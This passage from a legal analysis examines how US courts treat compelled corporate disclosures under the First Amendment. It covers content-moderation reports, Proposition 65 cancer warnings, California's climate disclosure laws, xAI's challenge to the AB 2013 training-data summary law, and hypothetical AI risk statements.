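The best support for the claim about opinions comes from a case about California's AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Platforms had to state whether their rules defined each of five kinds of content, and to provide any definitions. The five were harassment, foreign interference in politics, extremism or radicalization, racism or hate speech, and false information, whether spread deliberately or not. They also had to count the posts flagged in each category and explain what they had done about them. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly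 called Twitter, sued.

The trial judge applied Zauderer and refused to block the law. He reasoned that a platform only had to describe policies it already had, and that a platform with no definition of extremism could say so. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech, but he distinguished them from the platform's opinions about those terms. A platform that says whether posts about election fraud are misinformation takes a position on a political question. When California called the law a transparency measure, Smith replied, "transparency into what?" He held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, which California did not argue the law could survive. The ruling did not affect the duty to publish terms of service, which X Corp. had not appealed.

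Smith also considered the argument that a report is commercial speech if it might help customers choose a platform. He imagined a law that made a social media company reveal its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want to know, but the information would still be political. The example is a good answer to the idea that anything useful to a buyer is commercial speech. But it also weakens the claim about opinions, because a manager's party membership is a fact, and what the example shares with AB 587 is its political subject.

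In Book People v. Wong (2024), the Fifth Circuit was similarly skeptical of a Texas law that made companies rate the books they sold to public school libraries for sexual content. A bookseller had to weigh how explicit a passage was, its context, and whether it would offend community standards. The state education agency could overrule the rating, and a seller that would not adopt the agency's version could no longer sell to public schools. The court decided that the booksellers would probably win, because weighing these factors takes judgment and goes well beyond disclosing a fact. Objections to compelled opinions can help either political side, since Texas is a conservative state and California is a liberal one.

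Securities law is the main difficulty for the claim that requiring companies to state opinions should trigger strict scrutiny. For decades, companies selling shares to the public have had to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. Managers must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect the business. These duties require opinions and predictions, often unflattering ones, yet hardly anyone thinks the requirements deserve strict scrutiny. A few months before it ruled for the Texas booksellers, the Fifth Circuit applied Zauderer to the SEC's share buyback rule.

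A supporter of strict scrutiny can distinguish securities disclosure on several grounds. A company offering shares is proposing a sale, and its silence about a known danger could mislead the buyer. Its disclosure duties are long established, and it chooses its own words. Since 1995, federal law has also protected it from many investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, if it included suitable warnings.

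These differences are real, but none of them turns a prediction into a fact. Courts must therefore be considering something besides whether a statement is an opinion. The argument for strict scrutiny still holds in a narrower form, for compelled opinions on contested public questions that have little to do with a sale. It is less clear how that applies to a company's opinion about the dangers of its own product. California's climate disclosure laws, which the Ninth Circuit ruled on in 2026, raise a similar problem because they require some companies to describe financial risks.

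### Taking the state's side in a dispute

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, makes businesses warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. The list must include substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies as carcinogens. In 2015, IARC classified glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, as did other regulators around the world and California's own health hazard office. Farm groups and Monsanto, Roundup's maker, sued to avoid giving the warning.

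The standard warning described glyphosate as "known" to the state to cause cancer. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found this misleading because "known" has a technical meaning in the statute that shoppers would not guess. California had meanwhile drafted a more careful warning, which said that IARC considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, that the EPA considered it unlikely to be, and that other authorities had made similar determinations. It added that a person's risk depends on many factors, including the level and length of exposure.

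Two of the three judges also rejected the new version. They were willing to assume that every sentence was true, but they thought the warning as a whole still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe, which most regulators deny. They also objected to the word "risk". IARC studies hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Risk is the likelihood of cancer at the exposures people actually experience, and no regulator had found that glyphosate posed such a risk.

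In 2022, the same court had refused to let California enforce a warning about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods and drinks. Experts were more evenly divided in that case. IARC, the EPA and the US National Toxicology Program all classified acrylamide as some level of carcinogen, while the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute did not regard it as one. The court objected that the warning "elevates one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate".

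These rulings are good evidence that a warning can make a business take a side in a dispute, but weaker evidence for strict scrutiny. In the glyphosate litigation, the judges treated the warning as commercial speech, and California lost even under the intermediate test from Central Hudson.

The main precedent on the other side is CTIA v. Berkeley (2019). Berkeley, California, made phone retailers warn customers that carrying a phone in a pants or shirt pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit found each sentence of the notice accurate, applied Zauderer and declined to block it. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented in part. She thought the notice as a whole would mislead customers into thinking that carrying a phone was unsafe, and that too many warnings about minor risks amount to "crying wolf".

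The glyphosate majority distinguished Berkeley's notice because federal regulators already made manufacturers disclose much the same information. That requirement was undisputed, while California's warning relied on a disputed scientific finding. The distinction is fair, but the majority also judged the warning by its overall message, as Friedland had done in her dissent. Judge Mary Schroeder, dissenting in the glyphosate case, accused her colleagues of adopting the Berkeley dissent's method. The choice of method matters because a careful legislature can make every sentence accurate but has much less control over what a judge thinks readers will conclude.

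Schroeder's more serious objection was that companies can manufacture a dispute. She pointed to makers of hazardous products that had paid for studies to create doubt about the dangers. The majority conceded in a footnote that this worry might have some validity but saw no sign that the dispute over glyphosate had been manufactured. That was reasonable, given how many regulators disagreed with IARC. However, the opinion gives later judges little help in telling honest doubt from doubt a company has paid for.

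The majority's second reason for calling the warning controversial was that the businesses had to deliver a message they fundamentally disagreed with. Schroeder replied that every risk warning conflicts with a manufacturer's wish to sell more products. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges have in practice become warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that merely explain how it works. If so, courts may be hardest on disclosures about danger, which buyers often need most.

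Another objection is that a company giving its own assessment is not voicing the state's view. AB 587 did not require X Corp. to take any particular view of hate speech. Smith answered that platforms had to recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State". That answer is persuasive when the state's terms are politically loaded. A platform may sort posts by whether they threaten someone and not use the concept of radicalization at all, but its report must still address it. The answer is much less persuasive against a law that requires a company to report, in its own words, what it tested and what it concluded.

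A state might also try to solve the problem by putting its own name on the message, which Chen recommends so that readers don't attribute the statement to the business. The last glyphosate warning failed in court even though it began with the words "California Proposition 65 Warning". Most shoppers would probably have understood that the warning came from the state, but Monsanto would still have had to deliver it.

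Even Chen, who would uphold most factual disclosures, objects to a South Dakota law that made doctors tell patients that an abortion would end the life of "a whole, separate, unique, living human being". The full Eighth Circuit upheld the requirement in 2008. Chen thinks a court could strike it down even under a deferential test, partly because the meaning of "human life" is contested. His position is some evidence that people can worry about forcing speakers to take a side in a dispute without being hostile to regulation.

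FIRE, a free speech group that filed a brief in the X Corp. case, would go much further. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* objects to compelled speech in general, "whether that speech is an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata". The piece is mainly about bills that require labels or hidden watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. It accepts a narrow exception for factual disclosures that prevent deception in commercial speech. It describes X Corp. as a ruling against both the posting and the reporting requirements, but the court blocked only the parts that used the state's categories.

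FIRE warns in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that required labels would turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold". This objection fits a required statement that a model is dangerous, but it fits a watermark poorly, because "a computer made this picture" is not a view. Watermarks may still be a bad idea. FIRE points out that people could wrongly trust unmarked fakes, but that is a practical objection rather than one about being forced to express a view.

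### Indirect censorship

The argument about censorship comes mainly from the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), which Smith wrote less than three weeks before his X Corp. opinion. The case concerned a 2022 California law on online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to assess eight matters, including whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. It then had to plan how to reduce or eliminate the risks before any child used the service.

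California argued that a business could assess the risk of exposure without giving an opinion about which material was harmful. Smith used the state's own example to show that it could not. A student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service then recommends more material on the subject. The business cannot say whether this creates a risk until it decides which of that material harms children. It also has to act on that decision, so the state has in effect made it a censor. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that potentially harmful material could include reporting on war and school shootings, and online communities where children look for support.

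AB 587 created a milder form of the same pressure, since it did not require platforms to remove anything. Smith observed that platforms would be criticized whatever they answered, including for having no definitions. He took that effect into account but refused to consider whether state officials had intended it.

The censorship argument is strong when a company has to judge speech, but it does not easily extend to other risks. Smith wrote that requiring businesses to measure and report certain other types of risk "might not create a problem". He was troubled that the state had asked about children's exposure to speech it disfavored. He left open whether a narrower law could require companies to report whether a service uses design features to keep children online longer or collects sensitive information about them.

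The law professor Eric Goldman, who filed his own brief in the case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the decision would help invalidate laws requiring risk assessments, including laws on AI. If he is right, many state laws could be at risk. The National Law Review counted 20 state consumer privacy laws, 18 of which require assessments for certain high-risk uses of data. But Smith called the fear that his reasoning threatened other assessment laws "misguided". Goldman's prediction therefore depends on later judges reading the decision more broadly than Smith did. They could, because Smith wrote only that other assessment requirements "might not create a problem".

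AI makes the boundary harder to draw, because a language model's output is text. If a law required a developer to report how likely its chatbot is to spread misinformation, the developer would have to decide which statements count as misinformation, just as the businesses in NetChoice had to decide what harms children. A law requiring a developer to report how much a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus would also concern information. But the state could defend that law much better than the one on misinformation, by arguing that it is worried about a crime someone might commit with the instructions, whatever ideas they express.

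TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive what AI systems produce, and that most proposals to regulate their output would fail strict scrutiny. Its examples are restrictions, such as bans on AI companions for minors, whereas a risk report does not restrict output. A developer could still claim that the report will push it to suppress lawful answers, but it would need to show that pressure. In NetChoice, the law itself created the pressure by requiring companies to reduce the risks.

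### Whether the state can speak for itself

In the glyphosate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could post its concerns on its own website or run an advertising campaign. Either would let the state say what it believes without forcing Monsanto to say it too. Both are also less restrictive than a compelled warning, which counts in their favor under strict scrutiny.

But a state could run a campaign about almost any product, so this reasoning could defeat nearly every required warning. Campaigns are also not always an adequate substitute, because a label reaches people when they are about to buy or use a product, while a page on a state website reaches only those who look for it. Schroeder noted that voters had adopted Proposition 65 because they believed government agencies were failing to protect them.

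The claim is weaker still when the company has information that the state lacks. California could write its own warning about glyphosate because IARC and the EPA had published their findings, but it could not do the same with an AI developer's unpublished tests. A state might demand the results and let its own experts judge the danger, which would spare the developer from stating an opinion. But the state would need staff who understood the tests, and it would not learn what the developer thinks of them.

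Smith looked for less restrictive alternatives in X Corp. too. He suggested that a platform might disclose whether it moderates certain categories of content without defining them, or release a sample of the posts it had removed. The Ninth Circuit then declined to say whether laws requiring such disclosures would be constitutional, so a legislature that followed his suggestions could face another court challenge.

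### Three statements about an AI model

"This model scored 40% on a biology test" is a factual statement that anyone with the model and the test can check. A developer who thinks the test measures nothing useful is disputing what the score means. But the law could still add a characterization by dictating how the score is presented. If the developer had to print it under the heading "bioweapons risk", 40% might alarm readers who did not know that an ordinary textbook would help someone just as much. The Ninth Circuit recognizes that a literally true statement can mislead. Without the heading, the score should qualify for Zauderer review if the court sees the disclosure as commercial speech.

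Suppose a law requires a developer to say, "This score is above our danger threshold," and the developer chose the threshold. The statement compares two numbers, but choosing the threshold took judgment. X Corp. is the developer's best precedent, because Smith held that writing an opinion into company policy does not turn it into commercial speech. The state would cite the ruling on share buybacks, in which companies had to give their own reasons for a business decision. The state has the better argument, because the threshold concerns a product the developer sells, not hate speech or election fraud.

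If the legislature chose the threshold, the word "our" would be false, and the developer might have to call a model dangerous when it believed the model was safe. The wording "This score is above the threshold in state law" would avoid that problem. Berkeley's notice similarly referred to a federal limit, but it helped Berkeley that the limit was already in force and that phone makers already had to disclose it. A new threshold for AI might be as contested as the glyphosate warning.

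If a law made every developer print "This model could help cause mass casualties," the state would struggle to get Zauderer review in the Ninth Circuit. The statement both labels the product and predicts harm. Because "could" covers a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a billion, it also blurs the difference between hazard and risk, much as California's last glyphosate warning did. The law would have to satisfy Central Hudson if judges treated the statement as a product warning, and strict scrutiny if they did not. Under either test, the state would have to explain why it could not issue the warning itself.

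A law that asked the developer whether it believes the statement, and why, would be easier to defend because the developer could answer no. Its reasons would also tell the public more than a sentence that appeared on every model, including harmless ones. But a developer that had privately concluded its model was this dangerous could still object to revealing that conclusion. The outcome would then depend on whether judges read X Corp. as protecting a company's opinions generally or only those on political questions.

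## California's climate disclosure laws in the Ninth Circuit

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on three California disclosure duties in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez. The state had required large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, the emissions of their suppliers and customers, and the financial risks they face from climate change. The court let the state enforce the duty to report a company's own emissions and blocked the other two. The case is useful because the same judges applied the same precedents to three different kinds of statement.

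### What the laws require

SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their emissions every year in three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions along its supply chain, from its raw materials to the use of its products. For a large fruit canner, emissions from the gas it burns in its boilers are Scope 1, those from generating the electricity it buys are Scope 2, and those from the peach farms and the mills that make the steel for its cans are Scope 3.

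SB 261 has a lower threshold of $500 million. Every two years, a company must publish a report on its website about its climate-related financial risks and what it has done to reduce or adapt to them. These include physical risks, such as drought, and "transition" risks, such as the cost of new emissions rules. The reports follow a framework published in 2017 by an international task force of banks, insurers and other companies, under which a company describes how its strategy would hold up in several scenarios, including one in which the world limits warming to two degrees Celsius or less. The canner might have to discuss how a long drought would affect its peach supply and how a carbon tax would affect the price of steel. Gibson Dunn, the challengers' law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $50,000 a year.

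The judges estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### The path to the ruling

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. A coalition of business groups that included the US Chamber of Commerce sued the following January, arguing that the laws violate free speech, that the federal Clean Air Act overrides them, and that they burden interstate commerce. The trial court narrowed the case to the free speech claim (Jones Day, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*, 2025). On August 13, 2025, Judge Otis Wright refused a preliminary injunction because he thought both laws regulated commercial speech.

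The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026. The business groups asked the Ninth Circuit for a quick pause and, while waiting, applied to the Supreme Court. On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 but not SB 253. The groups then withdrew their Supreme Court application, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The judges gave no reasons for the pause. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce and one of the challengers, welcomed it because companies would otherwise have had to engage in "speech that can't be undone".

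At the hearing on January 9, 2026, the two sides disagreed about what makes a report commercial. The Chamber tied commercial speech to sales and marketing, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. California answered that the relevant transaction is investment, because lenders, insurers and shareholders use climate information to decide where to put money and how to price risk. The court later accepted California's view for one of the three duties.

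| Duty | Kind of speech | Test | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Climate risk reports | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

All three judges voted to block SB 261. Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the X Corp. opinion two years earlier, would also have blocked all of SB 253, so the duty to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions survived by a 2–1 vote.

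### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that Scope 1 and 2 figures are factual, come from a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions". WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her as writing that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". High emissions may warn an investor of lower returns. She added that SB 253, unlike laws that had failed in earlier cases, does not require companies to "attribute culpability" for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

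California offered three interests in support of these disclosures, and the court accepted two:

- **Informing investors.** The court found a substantial interest in giving investors accurate emissions data, which companies have and outsiders lack.
- **Reducing emissions.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that California had earlier disclaimed this goal. The court accepted it anyway and credited studies in which emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting.
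- **Preventing misleading speech.** The court rejected this one. California had pointed to companies that present themselves as green while lobbying against climate laws, but the judges did not consider that inherently misleading. They also saw no evidence that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead the public, Morrison Foerster reports.

The first SB 253 reports were not due until the day after the ruling, so the emissions studies must have examined other governments' rules. The court therefore let California rely on evidence from elsewhere, as Judge Koh had let Oregon do for drug prices.

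The Chamber also argued that the state should have covered only public companies or made its own emissions estimates, but the majority was not persuaded. Intermediate scrutiny gives a state some room to choose its methods, and an outsider's estimate of how much gas a canner burned would be a poor substitute for the canner's own fuel records.

The majority did not decide whether Zauderer applied, so its Scope 1 and 2 ruling could stand even if the Supreme Court confined Zauderer to misleading advertising, as xAI has asked it to do. The ruling would be in more danger if the Court limited commercial speech to advertising and sales.

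### Suppliers' and customers' emissions

Scope 3 figures describe what other companies and consumers emit. Nguyen found them "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions" to count as commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied.

She assumed that California's interests were compelling but ruled against the state on tailoring. A company would have to collect Scope 3 data from its suppliers and other businesses or estimate it from industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could encourage voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. It also called the link between these emissions and investment decisions "too attenuated". The state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

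The argument that the state could estimate emissions itself, instead of requiring companies to disclose them, failed for Scope 1 and 2 but succeeded for Scope 3. The difference is due partly to the stricter test applied to Scope 3 and partly to the nature of the data. If the canner would estimate a steel mill's emissions from an industry average, a state official can look up the same average.

### Climate risk reports

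The court objected to SB 261 mainly because it makes companies predict and evaluate. A risk report may discuss possible future laws and lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, and it may require the company to say how climate change should affect its business model. Nguyen wrote that this amounts to answering "a speculative and contested policy question" and described some of the required contents as "subjective ideological assessments". *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) also quotes the court's references to "value-laden" judgments and a "politically fraught" subject.

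This reasoning extends the Ninth Circuit's 2024 rulings on content moderation reports and on risks to children, both of which concerned opinions about speech. SB 261 instead covers a company's own finances. A company could now argue that a required forecast of its business risks deserves strict scrutiny if the subject is political enough.

Applying strict scrutiny, the court again said that California could use other means. The state could publicize disclosures that companies already make, give companies incentives to report voluntarily, or regulate emissions directly. It had also not shown that risk reports would reduce emissions.

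These alternatives are weaker than they look. Under strict scrutiny, an alternative normally counts only if it would serve the government's purpose about as well, and California offered evidence that voluntary reports are selective and inconsistent. Existing disclosures may also shrink, because the SEC proposed in June 2026 to rescind its 2024 climate disclosure rules (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Direct regulation of emissions would not give investors information about whether a canner can survive a drought, and it would burden the canner much more than a report. That result is consistent with the doctrine, because the First Amendment protects speech rather than a company's costs, but it gives legislatures a reason to prefer heavier regulation.

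### Reactions

Daryl Joseffer, who leads the US Chamber's litigation center, called the ruling an "important victory" that stopped the "most onerous" requirements, and told Reuters that the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. The Dispute Index reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that had filed a brief for the state, defended the laws.

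Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on climate, reaffirmed its support for both laws on the day of the ruling. It described the blocked part of SB 261 as disclosure of "climate transition risk". WilmerHale reads the decision more broadly, as holding that the entire law is likely unconstitutional, which would include the requirement to report physical risks such as floods.

Some environmental coverage was harsher. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026) overstates the ruling in its headline, because companies must still report their own emissions. But the summary's claim that the ruling covers companies' "biggest sources" of climate pollution is fair for those whose supply chains emit far more than they do.

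### Is an emissions figure free of judgment?

Companies calculate most emissions figures rather than measuring them. The canner multiplies the amount of gas it burned by a standard factor for how much carbon dioxide that gas produces. It must also decide how to count a factory it owns jointly with another company.

Scope 2 requires a more consequential choice. Suppose the canner buys 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits an average of 0.2 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Based on the grid average, its Scope 2 emissions are 20,000 tons. If it has also bought solar certificates covering all that electricity, another accepted method puts them at zero. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that companies follow for SB 253, a company in this position generally must report both figures. People disagree about which one better describes the company's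 effect on the climate.

The Chamber therefore had a point when it argued that SB 253 was not "purely factual" either, but the judgment involved is mostly technical. Once a company states its method, an outsider with the same fuel and electricity records can check the answer, whereas nobody can check in 2026 whether the canner correctly predicted a carbon tax in 2035. The court's distinction between historical facts and predictive judgments works better if it depends on whether someone can check the statement, rather than on whether the company used any judgment.

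That distinction does not explain why Scope 3 failed, because a supplier's emissions last year are also a historical fact. The court relied instead on who produced the emissions. Scope 2 fits that reasoning poorly, because the emissions from the canner's electricity usually come from a power station that another company owns, yet the majority treated them as part of the canner's own operations.

The difference between Scope 2 and the simplest parts of Scope 3 is one of degree. The canner controls how much electricity and steel it buys, and it has the bills for both. The difference grows for emissions several steps away, such as those of a mine that supplies the steel mill, for which the canner may have no records.

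The claim that Scope 3 emissions matter little to investors also depends on the industry. Most of a gasoline car's emissions come from driving it, which is Scope 3 for the manufacturer. An investor worried about stricter fuel rules would learn more from those driving emissions than from the emissions of the assembly plant. The court's best answer is that the investor could often estimate driving emissions from sales and fuel economy data. That argument is good for cars but weaker for products whose supply chains outsiders cannot see.

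### Are forecasts less useful than past figures?

Investors care about last year's emissions mainly because they help predict next year's costs. Nguyen's own comparison to product warnings depends on this, since high emissions are a warning only if they may reduce future returns. A company's report on those future costs should be at least as relevant to an investment. If two canners had identical emissions but one had all its factories on a flood plain, only the risk report would reveal the difference.

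A forecast can still be less reliable. Managers may play down a danger or fill the report with warnings too general to be useful. Companies may also use assumptions so different that investors cannot compare their reports. These problems are reasons to doubt that SB 261 would work well, which a court can consider under intermediate scrutiny, but they do not show that a forecast of a company's finances is unrelated to investment.

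Securities law already requires forecasts from listed companies, which makes the court's position harder to defend. California could not rely entirely on that tradition, because SB 261 also covers private companies that may never sell shares to the public. However, SB 253 covers private companies too, and the majority accepted their inclusion for Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice (2025) argued in its brief for California that SB 261 does not force companies to give opinions on climate change. This argument is persuasive for physical risks, since a canner can say that a drought would raise its costs without taking a position on climate policy. Even a forecast about a future in which governments limit warming can be conditional. For example, a company can say that steel would cost more if governments taxed carbon without endorsing the tax.

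The court's reasoning is stronger where a company must say how climate change ought to shape its strategy, or how likely a controversial law is to pass. A manager might reasonably prefer not to publish those opinions. But SB 261 also requires much less contentious disclosures, including facts about what the company has already done to protect itself, such as building a flood wall. The court would have followed its own distinction more closely if it had separated the parts of a company's report that state such facts from the parts that require predictions or policy views.

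### What remains undecided

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without it. If he decides it is not, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too, even though the appeals court found them likely constitutional. Nguyen raised severability at the January hearing, and the state's lawyer agreed that the trial court could consider it, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

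The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so both sides can present more evidence. California could look for proof that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions or that investors rely on it. The legislature could pass narrower laws in 2027. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) notes that another plaintiff has challenged both laws in a separate federal case in California.

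WilmerHale expected the deadline for asking a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal to fall around November 23, 2026. No petition appears to have become public by early December. Companies' first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, and Scope 3 reporting had been scheduled to begin in 2027.

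## xAI's challenge to California's training data law

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company has since become SpaceXAI, but the court papers keep the old name. AB 2013 asks developers almost entirely for facts about their products, so it should be one of the easier AI disclosure laws to defend. A trial judge refused to block it in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by early December.

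### What developers must post

Before a developer makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, it must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used to build the system. The duty reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again when a developer substantially changes a system, for example by retraining it. The summary must cover twelve topics:

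- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how they serve the system's intended purpose
- how many data points they contain
- what types of data points these are
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
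- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Developers can give the number of data points as a range, and can estimate it for datasets that keep changing. They don't have to publish the data itself. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defense systems available only to federal entities. It has no exemption for small companies or for models with downloadable weights, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

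AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the state attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The law also doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and developers have not disclosed much. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. Popular AI describes xAI's summary as similarly broad, with categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

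These thin summaries both help and hurt California. If they satisfy the law, complying is easy, and xAI can hardly argue that the burden is heavy. But customers learn very little from being told that a chatbot was trained on the public internet, which makes it harder for California to show that the law benefits anyone.

### Why Judge Bernal called the summaries commercial speech

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Ninth Circuit precedent required him to start from strict scrutiny unless the summaries counted as commercial speech.

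Judge Bernal decided that the required training data summaries probably count as commercial speech. They don't propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has also treated a required disclosure as commercial speech if it informs the parties to an actual or potential transaction. In the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, Bernal reasoned that people choose among competing AI models and that information about training data can help them decide which to use or trust.

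xAI replied that the law was really about politics. It quoted a legislative analysis that mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that California wanted to influence the views its models express by exposing what goes into them. Bernal noted that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that neither a legislator nor the statute had used it. None of the twelve topics asks about bias. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions, and saw nothing political in that. Some customers might avoid a model because they suspect its data has a political slant, but he thought they were entitled to.

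X Corp. v. Bonta, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked required reports on content moderation, did not control the case because California had chosen contested categories for those reports. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what a dataset contains but lets them describe it themselves.

The distinction works for most of the twelve topics but is weakest for the purpose of data cleaning. Cleaning is often routine, such as deleting duplicate pages. But a developer may also remove racist posts, or articles it regards as propaganda, to change the model's output. Requiring it to explain that choice comes close to requiring it to explain an editorial policy. On appeal, xAI has made this argument about both the cleaning topic and the topic on how datasets serve a system's purpose. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST that filed a brief for California,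 answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of deleting duplicates but too strong as a general claim. Still, a developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered out low-quality and harmful material. If a court found even this too close to opinion, it could block the cleaning topic and leave the other eleven in force.

### Why he applied intermediate scrutiny

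After classifying the summaries as commercial speech, Bernal had to choose between Zauderer review and intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as Zauderer requires. He applied Central Hudson anyway, explaining that the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising and that AB 2013 is "even further afield from the original context".

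That choice is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision on Berkeley's cell phone notice, which binds district judges in California. The court addressed this exact question and held that Zauderer applies even when a disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception. Bernal may have expected the Supreme Court to narrow Zauderer, but it has not done so yet.

On the Central Hudson test, xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that consumers care about a model's performance and have little use for technical details about its data. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he accepted that evidence might later show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that California had required more than it needed.

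The judge concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under Central Hudson but not a likelihood, which is normally required for an injunction. Both findings are consistent with xAI having, for example, a one-in-three chance of winning.

xAI also claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, because even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, and that the statute is unconstitutionally vague. Bernal refused an injunction on those claims as well, and they pose less of a threat to other AI disclosure laws than the free speech claim does.

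### Who has to produce the evidence

Bernal's caution gave xAI one of its best arguments on appeal. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes xAI's argument that California had asserted only an interest in "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal acknowledged curiosity was not enough but still ruled for the state because it might assert a better interest later.

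The government normally has to justify a law that regulates speech, and the Supreme Court held in Gonzales v. O Centro (2006) that whoever carries the burden of proof at trial also carries it at the injunction stage. NIFLA supports this, since California lost that case at the same stage partly for lack of evidence. If Bernal meant that there was too little evidence to tell whether AB 2013 passes Central Hudson, that should have counted against the state.

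California's best response is that Bernal did find a real interest. He treated it as common sense that some customers can use facts about training data, and Judge Koh held in the Oregon drug price case that a state may rely on common sense under intermediate scrutiny. A customer choosing a model for medical work, for example, has a practical reason to want those facts. But common sense supports disclosure on some topics more than on others, and a panel that takes the burden of proof seriously may want to know how customers use the information on each topic.

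### The arguments on appeal

xAI wants strict scrutiny. Its main argument is that commercial speech includes only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", a definition it takes from a 2001 Supreme Court opinion. LASST points out that xAI left out a word, because the opinion says that commercial speech is "usually defined" this way. The omission is embarrassing, but restoring the word doesn't settle how much further the category extends.

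xAI also argues that the summaries can't be commercial speech because it has no economic motive to publish them. By that reasoning, cigarette health warnings wouldn't be commercial speech either, since cigarette makers have no economic motive to print them. The Ninth Circuit has noted that courts often treat product disclosures as commercial speech even when they hurt the seller's business.

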